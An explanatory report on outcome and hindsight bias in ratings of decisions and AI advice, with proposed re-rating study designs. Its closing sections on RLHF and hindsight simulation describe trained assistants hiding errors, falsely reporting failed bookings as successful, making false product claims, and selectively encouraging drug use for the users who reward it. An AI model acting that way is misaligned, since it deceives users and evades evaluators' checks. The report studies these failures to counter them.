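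The pattern is harder to excuse when the student draws first from the mystery deck. A red card suggests that the deck contains plenty of red cards. If every mixture was equally likely to begin with, the chance of red on another draw is now about two-thirds. The student should stay with the mystery deck, but switches to the ordinary one, where the chance is 50%. If the first card is black, the chance of red on another draw from the mystery deck is only about one-third, so switching is right.

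The student who lost had therefore made the better second choice. Participants who cared about decision quality should have trusted that student more than the one who won. Instead, 12 participants became less willing to let the loser decide, while 13 became more willing to let the winner decide. A few participants did notice that the first draw gave information about the deck.

Scoring in dollars is a weakness, because a person who has just imagined winning $40 may feel readier to part with a dollar, whatever they think of the other student. But Baron and Hershey also asked what participants thought of the student as a decision maker. Most answered "average". Among the rest, 6 rated the student above average and 4 below after the wins, compared with 2 above and 11 below after the losses. So opinions of the student seem to have followed the results too. Only one of the participants whose willingness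 had followed the results gave the result as a reason.

### A replication with separate groups

Twenty students are too few to estimate the size of an effect precisely. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online, after registering their main hypotheses and analyses. This time each person read only one ending, so nobody could compare the two or repeat an earlier rating. Before rating the decision, participants had to correctly answer questions about the risk, the benefit, the result and who had decided.

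The decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure when the physician made it, and 1.76 and 0.90 when the patient did. Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two scores by the typical spread of individual scores, was 1.10 for the physician and 0.77 for the patient. Psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large.

In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, the same two gaps were 0.90 and 0.25 points. The replication's gaps were larger, which fits the idea that people who see both outcomes rate the two cases more alike to stay consistent. But the participants also differed, and Aiyer and colleagues warn against comparing effect sizes across the two designs.

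Far fewer participants this time, only 44, thought results shouldn't count. They still rated the decision 0.75 points higher after a success (d = 0.64), although with so few people the true d could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.1. On a five-point scale of whether the result should count, the averages in the four groups ranged from 4.1 to 4.5.

So Baron and Hershey's students mostly broke a rule they accepted, that results should not count, whereas most people in the replication did not accept the rule. They may have taken "the decision" to include how it ended. Or they may have been defending their ratings, which they gave just before being asked whether results should count. When they explained their ratings in their own words, only about one in six mentioned the result.

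The failure also didn't turn approval into disapproval. Even after it, the average rating stayed on the "correct" side of zero.

Across these experiments, the gap between ratings after good and bad results ranges from about 5% of the scale, in the fourth experiment, to about 23%, for the physician in the replication. On a scale from 1 to 5, that would be 0.2 to 0.9 points. If people judge an assistant's advice the same way, sound advice with clearly stated risks could score that much lower after a failure than after a success.

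### Do bad results lower ratings, or do good results raise them?

To tell whether the good or the bad result shifted people's judgments, researchers also need ratings made with no result given. Neither Baron and Hershey's medical cases nor the replication included these. Damnjanović, Ilić and colleagues (2019) added them in *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context*. They asked 46 parents of young children to judge four decisions by other parents who had gone against an authority's advice. Every participant rated each decision with a good result, with a bad result and with no result, in two sessions a week apart. The scale ran from 1 (the worst possible decision) to 7 (the best possible).

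| Subject of the decision | No result given | After a bad result | After a good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recreational sport | 3.61 | 2.85 (−0.76) | 5.20 (+1.59) |
| Starting school | 4.37 | 3.22 (−1.15) | 5.00 (+0.63) |
| Car sickness | 4.39 | 3.00 (−1.39) | 4.83 (+0.43) |
| Vaccination | 1.37 | 1.26 (−0.11) | 1.76 (+0.39) |
| Average | 3.44 | 2.58 (−0.85) | 4.19 (+0.76) |

On average, good and bad results moved the ratings by similar amounts in opposite directions. The researchers had expected bad results to matter more, but they did so only for the school and car sickness decisions, where the rise after a good result could have been chance. For sport, a good result raised the rating twice as much as a bad one lowered it.

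The fall for the vaccination decision was also too small to distinguish from chance. Damnjanović and colleagues suggest that parents judge such an important matter by a firm social norm, which keeps outcomes from swaying their opinion. A simpler explanation, which they also mention, is that the rating could not fall much further, because parents already rated the decision not to vaccinate at 1.37, close to the bottom of the scale.

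Ratings of AI answers can have the same problem at the top of the scale, where bad luck can lower a 5 but good luck can't raise it.

Some of the movement in the table may have been reasonable, because the parents did not know the exact odds, unlike the students who judged the roulette gambles.

### Remembering the odds wrongly

Users of an assistant rarely see exact odds, so they have to judge how likely a result was, and hindsight bias can distort that judgment. Baron and Hershey describe the classic demonstration, published by the psychologist Fischhoff in 1975. He gave people accounts of a situation and asked for the probabilities of several possible outcomes. He told some of them which outcome had occurred and asked what probability they or other people would have given it without knowing that. They gave that outcome a higher probability than people who hadn't been told.

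A result can lower a rating in two ways. Suppose an assistant recommends a used car, and nothing in the car's records points to a fault. The buyer would have put the chance of a major repair in the first year at 10%. After the gearbox fails, the buyer believes the chance had always looked more like 30%. A risk that high would have made the recommendation worse advice, so the buyer takes a point off the rating. The buyer then takes off another point out of annoyance at the repair bill. The first point is lost to hindsight bias, which changed the odds the buyer remembers. The second is lost to outcome bias, which affects the rating directly and could do so even if the buyer remembered the 10% perfectly.

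Baron and Hershey printed the probabilities in their cases because they wanted to measure only the direct effect of outcomes. They expected outcome bias and hindsight bias to combine outside the laboratory, though they noted that nobody had yet shown hindsight bias to distort judgments of decision quality.

One explanation for why the result sways people who already know the odds is that it draws their attention to some arguments and away from others. A death on the operating table makes the risk of death stand out, even to someone trying to think back to the moment of the decision. In Baron and Hershey's second experiment, which tested this explanation, 41 students learned how each decision had ended and then rated the importance of each argument for and against it. For physicians' decisions to operate, students gave the favourable arguments relatively more weight after a success. They did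 not do this for patients' decisions or decisions about diagnostic tests, but outcome bias appeared there too, so attention explains at most part of the bias.

Aiyer and colleagues found that people who had read about a successful operation were more inclined to think most others would have chosen it (4.04 versus 3.78 on a five-point scale), although both groups knew the same odds. In an exploratory analysis, this belief accounted for about 15% of the outcome bias.

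### Do people judge AI more by its results?

All of these experiments concern human decisions, so applying their results to chatbots is an argument by analogy. The closest studies of AI each lack part of Baron and Hershey's design. In each one, either people did not know everything relevant, the result did not vary, or people judged something other than the quality of the advice.

The best-known claim on the subject is that people "judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes". It comes from *How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021), in which nearly 6,000 Americans reacted to stories where either a person or a machine did the same thing. Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* explains that, in the statistical model behind the claim, judgments of machines depended almost entirely on how much harm people saw, while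 judgments of humans depended on harm multiplied by perceived intention. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) cites the work as a set of more than 80 randomised experiments.

One of the stories comes close to a test of outcome bias, because readers knew the odds. A tsunami is approaching a town of 10,000 people. The decision-maker can either save half of them for certain or try to evacuate everyone, with a 50% chance of success. Some readers learned that a politician made the choice and others that an algorithm did, and each reader saw only one ending.

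After a failed evacuation, readers considered the algorithm's decision more harmful and less moral than the politician's identical decision. They also preferred the politician when the evacuation succeeded, and judged the two about equally only when the decision-maker chose the safe option. Lower ratings for the algorithm after both success and failure don't by themselves show that results matter more when people judge machines. For that, the gap between success and failure would have to be wider for the algorithm than for the politician. People may simply not want an algorithm to take risks with people's lives.

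The general claim is also harder to support because the model uses harm as readers perceived it. In the tsunami story, readers perceived more harm from the same failure when an algorithm was responsible. Their view of the algorithm may therefore have influenced how harmful they thought the result was, as well as the reverse.

Other studies find little difference between humans and machines. In Stachowicz and Idzikowska's experiment, 212 participants rated on a five-point scale how willing they would be to take advice from the same source again. When they had imagined following advice that failed, willingness averaged 1.86 for an AI algorithm and 2.04 for a human expert, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.188). Every story ended badly, so the study can't show how much a good result would have helped either adviser. Participants also gave no rating before they learned the result.

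Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Decision Making*, studied how universities allocate topics to students. People's view of the allocation depended on whether the result was favourable, not on whether an AI system or a human had made it. This supports the idea that results sway judgments of AI, but no more than they sway judgments of people. But the study concerned perceptions such as fairness, and a person can call an allocation unfair without meaning that it was badly reasoned.

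*Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) reports that after good results, people judged someone who had delegated a task equally whether they had relied on a machine or on another human. After bad results, people judged the delegator less harshly if the machine had caused the failure. A manager might therefore be blamed less for an AI system's bad luck than for a colleague's, but this doesn't tell us how people then judge the system.

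In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) showed 900 participants sequences of eight successes and failures and asked whether they would count on the next attempt to succeed. Depending on the group, the same sequences supposedly came from an AI model predicting share prices, a human doing the same, or rolls of dice. Participants counted on success more often after mostly successful records than after mostly unsuccessful ones. The difference was 61 percentage points for humans, 56 for AI and 30 for dice. The gap between humans and AI was not significant in a simple comparison, but it was in a regression that used every individual answer.

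If people judged machines mainly by results, we might have expected the AI records to influence participants most. But a forecaster's record is evidence of skill, so participants were right to respond to it. Even the dice records carried some information, because participants didn't know what number counted as a success. The experiment therefore measures how people learn from results, not how much results mislead them.

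A second part of the experiment comes closer to testing the effect of luck. Herold and colleagues randomly arranged for the most popular answers to turn out right or wrong, then told participants how many of their own answers had been correct. Participants then chose between AI and human predictions for a final round. Of those who had been using AI predictions, 65% stayed with AI when the popular answers were right and 47% when they were wrong. Of those who had been using human predictions, 25% stayed with humans when the popular answers were right and 12% when they were wrong. The effect of the feedback did not differ significantly between AI and human predictions.

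*Can advisors eliminate the outcome bias in judgements and outcome-based emotions?* reports that clients who are convinced that advice is optimal find it easier to accept that good advice can end badly. However, they have a stronger emotional reaction to a bad result than if they had received no advice. An assistant that explains the odds clearly might therefore keep its quality rating after a bad outcome but still get a lower satisfaction rating.

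## How can a study tell justified revision from outcome bias?

Baron and Hershey isolated outcome bias by telling people the odds and varying only the result. Studies of AI answers have mostly given every rater the same kind of information between the two ratings, so a lower second score could reflect justified revision, outcome bias or drift. Researchers can separate these explanations by randomly assigning raters to receive different kinds of information before the second rating.

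### Four groups

Suppose a traveller asks an assistant which trains to book. The assistant recommends a route with one change and says 12 minutes is plenty of time for it. Participants read the conversation and rate the advice from 1 to 5. The researchers then randomly assign each participant to one of four groups, and everyone rates the advice again. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Group | What participants learn between the ratings | Mean rating shift |
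|---|---|---|
| (a) | Nothing relevant | −0.1 |
| (b) | The facts: public records, which the assistant could have looked up, show that travellers made this connection on only 60 of the last 100 days | −1.0 |
| (c) | The outcome: the traveller missed the connection | −1.1 |
| (d) | The facts, then the outcome | −1.4 |

Group (a) is the no-reveal control, so its shift of −0.1 is drift. Ratings in group (b) fell by 0.9 points more than in group (a), as raters corrected approval they had given while uninformed. Ratings in group (d) fell by 0.4 points more than in group (b). That extra drop is outcome bias, because group (d) already knew how risky the connection was when they heard that the traveller had missed it.

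Members of group (d) should not rate the advice between the two reveals, because that would give them another score to stay consistent with. Group (a) should spend the same time reading something irrelevant, such as a history of the station, so that the groups differ only in what they learn.

The last subtraction assumes that the outcome adds no information about the advice beyond the facts. That is nearly true here, since one more failure after 60 successes in 100 days lowers the success rate only from 60% to 59.4%. But participants might distrust the records, or suspect that the assistant overlooked engineering works announced for that day. To check, researchers can ask groups (b) and (d) how likely the next traveller is to make the same connection. If both say about 60%, the outcome has not changed their view of the odds. If group (d) says 45%, some of the 0.4 points may come from hindsight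 bias or doubts about the records, so the researchers can't attribute the whole difference to a direct effect of the result.

A study needs the control group because people are not very consistent when they rate AI answers. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared 683 pairs of nearly identical chatbot exchanges, each pair rated by the same person. In 136 of them, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. This is an extreme case, from a set of 44 that the researchers examined because the scores disagreed. It also suggests that a study should use answers people have some reason to hold an opinion about.

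Studies need large groups so that random inconsistency in people's ratings averages out. If individual shifts have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, researchers need about 140 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 points between groups.

Dropping erratic raters instead would change the opinions in the sample as well as the noise. In a second dataset, where people judged how harmful various requests were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. In a re-rating study, a large change may also be the effect that the researchers want to measure.

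### When people learn only the outcome

Group (c) resembles most real users, who find out what happened but never see the records. Its members should lower their scores somewhat, because a missed train is evidence that the connection was tight. The researchers ask participants some extra questions after the first rating to work out how much the scores should fall.

Suppose participants think there is a 75% chance that the connection is reliable, meaning that 96% of travellers make it, and a 25% chance that it is risky, meaning that 60% do. They would give the advice 4.2 points if they knew the connection was reliable and 3.0 if they knew it was risky, so their first rating is 3.9. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the connection is reliable drops to 23% after a miss:

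(0.75 × 0.04) / (0.75 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.40) = 0.03 / 0.13 ≈ 0.23

The fair rating is then about 3.28, which is 0.62 points lower. Group (c) fell by 1.0 point after subtracting drift, so its members lowered their ratings about 0.4 points too much. That agrees with the estimate from groups (b) and (d). If the two estimates had differed, the researchers would have had reason to doubt either the stated beliefs or the assumption that the facts were exhaustive.

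Researchers should calculate the fair fall for each person and then average the results. Suppose half the participants start at 60% and half at 90%. Their average belief is still 75%, but the fair average fall is 0.54 points instead of 0.62, because the change under Bayes' rule depends on where each person starts.

All four groups should answer the extra questions, because thinking about the odds may make people more careful. For the same reason, the results may understate outcome bias among users who haven't been asked to think about the odds.

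### Sound and unsound advice, good and bad results

If a study includes only unsound advice and bad results, researchers can't tell outcome bias from a general tendency to rate answers more harshly with every new piece of information. They also need cases where the advice was sound and cases where the traveller caught the train.

The assistant's words can stay the same throughout. Some participants see records showing that travellers made the connection on 96 of the last 100 days, so the advice is sound, while others see records showing 60. Participants who don't see the records can't know which version they are in, so the full design needs nine groups of 140 people, or 1,260 participants. The table gives the shifts we should expect from fair raters with the beliefs above, leaving out drift.

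| | No result given | Train caught | Train missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No records** | 0 | +0.1 | −0.6 |
| **96 of 100 days** | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| **60 of 100 days** | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

A fair rater's numbers are the same across each of the two lower rows. Outcome bias would raise them when the traveller caught the train and lower them when the traveller missed it. If they fell in both cases, something other than the result would be the cause, such as irritation at another interruption.

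The column without a result shows whether good or bad luck distorts the ratings more, as the same condition did in Damnjanović and colleagues' study of parents.

In the bottom middle cell, the advice was poor but the traveller was lucky. If ratings there recover from −0.9 to −0.5, the lucky outcome has reversed almost half of the drop caused by learning the facts.

### Asking about one thing at a time

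Raters may interpret a question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on. Each may still give the same score every time, so asking them to rate twice won't reveal the difference. In a re-rating study, a rater's interpretation could also change between ratings. For example, "helpful" might mean "clear" before the journey and "got me there" afterwards.

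The study should therefore ask separate questions, worded as narrowly as possible:

| What the question measures | Possible wording | Should a missed train change the score of someone who has seen the records? |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | "Is it true that 12 minutes is plenty of time for this change?" | Hardly at all |
| Quality | "Considering only what anyone could have found out at the time, how good was this advice?" | No |
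| Benefit | "How well did the journey go for the traveller?" | Yes |
| Willingness to ask again | "Would you ask this assistant about trains again?" | Hardly at all |

The benefit question needs different wording the first time, such as "How well do you expect the journey to go?" Its shift compares an expectation with an event, so it shouldn't be averaged with the other questions' shifts.

The study should also include an ordinary satisfaction question, because that is what companies usually ask. It should come before these four questions, since answering them would teach participants to distinguish good advice from good luck. The quality question also includes a reminder to disregard the result, which may reduce the bias. Researchers can measure this effect by leaving the reminder out for a random half of participants.

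A question about responsibility would not be a good substitute for the quality question, because a high score could reflect credit as well as blame. When Aiyer and colleagues repeated the bypass case, they asked how responsible the decision-maker was for going ahead with the operation. Participants assigned more responsibility after a success (6.01 on a seven-point scale) than after a failure (5.51).

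### Remembering the first score

People who remember rating an answer 5 may rate it 5 again to appear consistent. Random assignment doesn't solve this, because the control group has no change of opinion to suppress, while the other groups do. Comparing the groups therefore underestimates the effect of learning the truth or the outcome.

Researchers have tested how serious the problem is in political surveys. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) compared designs across six studies and found that asking a question twice generally gave the same results as asking once, with much better precision. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) repeated the test with 13,163 people and found that effects were on average 20% smaller when people answered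 twice. However, standard errors were typically about half as large for the same number of people, so the paper still recommends asking twice in most cases.

If the same shrinkage applied to the train study, a true outcome bias of −0.5 would appear as −0.4. The shrinkage could be greater for the ratings that matter most here, those of 5 out of 5. Rettig, Höhne and Blom (2022) found in *Memory Effects* that people recall their extreme answers better than their moderate ones.

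A few minutes of other tasks between the ratings may not help. In *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020) found that 60% of respondents could reproduce their earlier answer after about 20 minutes, and estimated that 17% of these did so from memory. Longer gaps within the survey didn't reduce the effect of memory, nor did a task designed to interfere with it. Jordan and colleagues also randomized the gap, and putting more questions between the two measurements did not bring the effects closer to their full size.

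A gap of several days might make people forget, but some would not return. When Damnjanović and colleagues held their second session a week after the first, 19 of the 65 parents dropped out. If the participants who feel most misled are the ones who leave, those who remain will look too forgiving. Researchers should at least compare dropout rates between groups.

A better remedy is to add two groups that rate only once, after the reveal. One sees only the records, and the other sees the records and the result. If their average scores differ by 0.5 while the gap among people who rated twice is 0.4, the wish to be consistent has probably hidden a fifth of the bias. The group that sees only the records also shows how people rate the advice when they know the facts from the start. If that group gives it 2.9 and people who rated twice end at 3.4, the people who rated twice have not fully corrected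 their first impression.

Asking participants whether they changed their minds cannot replace recording both scores. In Jordan and colleagues' study, half of the people whose answers changed said their opinion had stayed about the same, and another 11% reported a change in the wrong direction.

### Guessing what the researchers want

When participants rate an answer, learn that it was wrong and then see the same question again, they can easily guess that the researchers expect a lower score. Psychologists call the resulting distortion an experimenter demand effect.

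Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested for demand effects in studies with over 12,000 participants and argue that online survey experiments are fairly resistant to them. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, reviewed economic experiments and conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with these effects. But participants can guess the purpose of a re-rating study unusually easily, so its designers shouldn't rely on these general findings.

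Researchers can make the purpose less obvious by including answers that turn out to be right and by introducing every reveal in the same neutral words. They can also deliberately provoke participants' wish to please and measure its effect, as *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) describes. In the train study, researchers would tell some participants that they expect second ratings to be lower and others that they expect them to be higher. The difference between the two groups' scores suggests how much a wish to please could change the results. Across 11 classic tasks, the bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, that is about 0.16 points, which is small compared with a correction of 0.9 points but not compared with an outcome bias of 0.4.

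Excluding participants who guess the hypothesis is risky in a re-rating study, because people who have just seen a reveal are more likely to guess correctly than people in the control group. Removing them would leave groups that are no longer comparable. Aiyer and colleagues excluded a few people for this and other reasons, which made little difference to their results. Jordan and colleagues similarly warn about sorting people by any answer they give after the treatment. To make sure participants understand the reveal, researchers can require them to answer questions about it correctly before going on, as Aiyer and colleagues did, without excluding those who need a second attempt.

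### Choosing answers with high first ratings

Researchers who study uninformed approval will naturally want to look at wrong answers that users rated highly. But some of those scores were high by chance, and they would have fallen anyway. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If ratings average m, and r is the correlation between two ratings of the same answer when nothing happens in between, then the expected second rating is roughly

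m + r × (first rating − m)

If ratings average 3.5 and first and second ratings correlate at 0.6, people who first gave a 5 should average 4.4 the second time, even without any reveal. A company that asked only users who had clicked thumbs up to reconsider would lose some approval through this regression to the mean alone.

Researchers can use the control group to correct for this if they apply the same selection to every group. For example, they can take everyone who first gave a 5 and compare those who then saw the records with those who then read about the station. They can also have separate raters pick out the attractive wrong answers, so that the selection doesn't depend on the participants' own first scores.

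High first scores also leave no room for good luck to raise them, so bad luck will seem to have more influence than good luck. Similarly, someone in group (d) whose opinion has dropped to 1 after reading the records can't go any lower on hearing about the missed train, so the measured outcome bias will be too small. A scale from 0 to 100 leaves more room, and so does using advice that people initially rate near the middle.

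### Who learns the result, and how bad it is

In the shopping experiment, Liang and colleagues gave the reveal only to people who had bought something. List (2025), in *The Experimentalist Looks Within*, explains in general terms why comparing people who chose a treatment with people who did not is misleading. The two groups may have differed from the start, and the treatment may affect them differently. For instance, buyers may have trusted the chatbot more than non-buyers did, which would make their first scores higher and leave more room for them to drop.

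The train study avoids this because everyone learns what happened to the same traveller, whether or not they would have booked that route themselves. However, reading about a stranger's journey is less involving. If researchers want people to judge their own choices, they can randomly assign those who followed the advice to learn the result either at once or after the second rating. This comparison is fair, but it applies only to people who follow advice.

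Studies should also account for the severity of the outcome. Aiyer and colleagues cite a study by Tostain and Lebreuilly in which people held a driver more responsible for an unintentional accident when its consequences were severe. A study that uses only catastrophic failures may therefore find more outcome bias than one that uses only minor failures. Researchers can vary the harm at random. For example, the traveller who misses the connection might wait 20 minutes for the next train, or four hours because of an unexpected cancellation.

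A study should not vary anything the assistant knew in advance. If the traveller had mentioned a job interview, a 4% risk of missing the train might have been too high, and harsher ratings would be partly justified. All raters should learn about such stakes before their first rating.

### One person, several answers

Researchers can save money by asking each participant to judge several answers, but someone who has just learned that one answer was false will read the next one more suspiciously. Their "immediate" rating of that next answer is then not quite as uninformed as the first. One solution is to collect all the first ratings before revealing anything.

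A harder problem arises if the same person judges one answer with the facts alone and another with the facts and the outcome. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, work out what happens when half the participants go through two conditions in one order and half in the other. Averaging over both orders gives

estimated effect = true effect + δ/2

where δ is the carryover gap, the difference between the two orders in how much the first condition affects the second score. Carryover does no harm if it is equal in both orders. But hearing about a missed train may colour the next judgment more than reading a table of records does.

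Researchers often run a statistical test for carryover and go ahead if it finds nothing. Liu and Zhang show that this is unsafe because the test is too weak. They took real data from a survey experiment with a three-point scale and subtracted 0.20 points from the second answers of people who followed one of the orders, and the test did not detect the change.

They recommend explaining why the gap should be small and then calculating how large it would have to be to overturn the result. If a pooled estimate of outcome bias is −0.4, carryover could account for all of it only if the gap were 0.8 points. Carryover can't affect each person's judgement of the first answer they see, so researchers can always analyse those judgements separately.

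### A regression for the four groups

A regression can estimate all the comparisons at once. For the four groups in the first table, a suitable model is

Y₂ = α + λY₁ + βF + γO + θ(F × O) + ε

Y₁ and Y₂ are a person's first and second ratings. F is 1 if the person saw the facts and 0 otherwise, O is 1 if the person learned the outcome and 0 otherwise, and ε is the variation that the model leaves unexplained. In words, the model predicts the second score from the first score and from what the person learned in between. The invented results give these estimates:

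| Term | Meaning | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| β | Effect of the facts alone, (b) minus (a) | −0.9 |
| γ | Effect of the outcome alone, (c) minus (a) | −1.0 |
| θ | How much the outcome's effect changes once people know the facts | +0.6 |
| γ + θ | Effect of the outcome on people who know the facts, (d) minus (b) | −0.4 |

The positive θ means that 0.6 of the 1.0 points lost in group (c) disappear when people have the records. People deducted those 0.6 points because the missed train was evidence about the connection, and the deduction matches the fair fall of 0.62 from Bayes' rule. The remaining 0.4 points are outcome bias.

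Jordan and colleagues likewise used the first answer as a predictor in their model for experiments where each person saw only one version. This is more flexible than analysing the rating shift, which amounts to fixing λ at 1. When ratings are noisy, λ will be below 1, and the model accounts for high scores tending to fall and low ones tending to rise.

For the nine-group version, F becomes two variables, one for each set of records, and O becomes two, one for each result. If people judge several answers, the standard errors must account for the correlation between scores from the same person. The study should also use many varied answers, and the model should let the effects differ between them. If a thousand people rate one piece of advice about trains, we can learn precisely how people react to that advice, but very little about how they react to advice in general.

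### When there is no answer key

Personal advice is harder to study because there are no records to look up. In the case of the woman who asked an assistant whether she had been unfair to her sister and was told that her reaction was understandable, the researchers need something to show group (b) in place of the facts.

One possibility is the sister's account of the quarrel. It may contain things that the woman left out or never knew, but it is just as one-sided as hers, and the assistant had no access to it. If the account makes the woman look worse, she may reasonably decide that the answer was mistaken. But she should lower her score for the answer's quality only if the assistant ought to have noticed that it had heard only one side. For example, it could have asked what the sister would say.

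Another option is a panel of independent readers who give two separate verdicts. They first read only what the woman wrote and judge whether the assistant's answer was reasonable from that alone. Then they read both accounts and judge who was unfair. The first verdict assesses the quality of the advice, and the second is the nearest available substitute for correctness. The panel should finish before anyone knows how the quarrel ended, or outcome bias may affect its verdicts too.

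Participants should see how the panel divided and what reasons its members gave. A split of 18 to 2 is a better reason to reconsider than a split of 11 to 9, but in either case the woman may have values that the panel doesn't share. If she keeps her rating, that is therefore weaker evidence of stubbornness than if she had seen a railway's records. The study should also include quarrels in which the panel sided with the user, so that a second opinion isn't always bad news.

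The comparison between groups (d) and (b) is affected most. If the sister stops answering calls, even someone who has read both accounts learns how hurt she was, and may reasonably think less of advice that made light of the quarrel. Because raters can now learn something from the outcome that they couldn't learn from the facts, the extra fall in group (d) mixes outcome bias with justified revision. Asking both groups how hurt they think the sister was would give some idea of how much raters learned from her silence.

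Researchers also can't randomly assign how a real quarrel ends. They can in written stories, but then participants have to imagine a conflict that isn't theirs. With real quarrels, researchers can still randomly choose who reads the other person's account, which is enough to compare groups (a) and (b). However, the other person has to agree to take part, and those who agree are probably on better terms with the user than those who refuse.

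## What happens when an assistant is trained on ratings given after the outcome?

A company that distrusts immediate ratings could train its assistant on hindsight ratings instead. Liang and colleagues tested this with simulated customers and outcomes, and call their method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). They used it to train the chatbot in the shopping experiment whose ratings held steady after customers learned what they had bought.

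### What assistants learn from raters who can't see everything

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) had already described the problem that RLHS addresses. It studied raters who see only part of what an assistant does. In its main example, an assistant tries and fails to install software on a user's computer. The assistant can leave the error message on the screen or send it somewhere the user won't look. A user who sees no error doesn't know whether the installation worked. If users assume it did, they prefer the screen without the error, and training on their preferences teaches the assistant to hide errors.

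In symbols, let G(s) be the true value of a course of events s. The rater sees only some observations o, forms a belief B(s | o) about what happened, and judges by the expected value under that belief:

G_obs = Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

Ordinary RLHF trains the assistant to maximise G_obs instead of G. Lang and colleagues proved that when this leads to worse behaviour, the assistant must show *deceptive inflation*, *overjustification* or both. Deceptive inflation means making results look better than they are, as with the hidden error. Overjustification means sacrificing some real value to make a good impression, for instance by filling the log with needless detail. G_obs would equal G if raters reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the assistant behaves, because they would then allow for how often a clean screen hides a failure. Lang and colleagues consider such raters unrealistic.

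In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced such behaviour by training Llama-3-8B on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. In one task, the assistant tried to book a trip and got an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of travelling. In another task, only 2% of users rewarded the assistant for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. The assistant learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged them, but gave the others appropriate advice, so a company that tested it on typical users might not notice anything wrong.

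### Simulating the outcome before asking for feedback

RLHS adds one step to the usual way of collecting preferences from simulated users. In the shopping version, the steps are:

1. A program invents three products with prices and features, and a customer with one firm requirement.
2. The simulated customer talks to the chatbots of two shops.
3. The customer buys a product or leaves with nothing.
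4. A simulator, which is also a language model, works out the result and tells the customer. With *partial hindsight*, the customer learns whether the purchased product has the required feature. With *oracle hindsight*, the customer also learns about the other products.
5. The customer says which shop gave the more satisfactory service, and training makes the assistant more likely to talk like the preferred chatbot.

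Ordinary RLHF with simulated users leaves out step 4. In the main experiments, the larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated both the customer and the results.

The added step changes what the customer is judging. *Foresight value* is how good the user expects the results to be after talking to the assistant. *Hindsight value* is how good they turn out to be. If u(o) is the worth of an outcome o to the user, then

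foresight value = Σ P(o | what the user believes after the conversation) × u(o)

hindsight value = Σ P(o | what the user actually does) × u(o)

Of the three televisions from the start of the report, B costs $1,475 and has 8K resolution, and C costs $953 and has only 4K. Suppose an 8K television is worth $1,600 to the customer and a 4K one $500, and the customer is 90% sure that whatever the chatbot says is true. The table compares an honest chatbot with one that claims C has 8K.

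| Chatbot | Purchase | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | B | 0.9 × 1,600 + 0.1 × 500 − 1,475 = $15 | 1,600 − 1,475 = $125 |
| Misleading | C | 0.9 × 1,600 + 0.1 × 500 − 953 = $537 | 500 − 953 = −$453 |

The misleading chatbot looks $522 better than the honest one before the outcome is revealed, but is $578 worse afterward. Feedback based on what the customer expects therefore rewards an assistant for raising false hopes. Feedback given after the outcome removes that reward, because the assistant's words can't change the television's resolution.

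Some consequences take years to appear, and no simulation can run forever. Liang and colleagues proved a limit on how much a shorter one can miss. Suppose that each step into the future counts γ times as much as the step before, and that the value of a single step lies between r_min and r_max. If the simulation covers N steps after the conversation, the estimated difference in value between two assistants is wrong by at most

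γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and values between 0 and 1, the whole future is worth at most 10 points. The error can be as large as 9 points with no hindsight, but it is less than 0.05 after 50 steps of hindsight. The accompanying result about raters assumes that they tend to prefer the outcome that is really better for them and make only random mistakes, so it doesn't cover outcome bias.

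### Results in the simulated shop

Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B in two ways. In *offline* training, the model learns from a fixed set of compared conversations. In *online* training, it keeps producing new conversations, which a reward model scores. The researchers rescaled the satisfaction ratings to compare them with true utility, which is −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase and at most 1 for a suitable one.

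| Training | Feedback | Normalised rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Offline | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Online | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Online | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Customers gave almost nothing but top ratings to the assistant trained online on immediate feedback. But their average utility was −0.71, which means that between 71% and 86% of them bought a product without the feature they needed. When the assistant was trained with partial hindsight, that share was at most 41%. Customers rated this assistant much lower, but their ratings were much closer to what they had gained.

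Online training on immediate feedback did more damage than offline training, probably because a model that keeps generating new replies has more chances to be rewarded for false claims that please customers.

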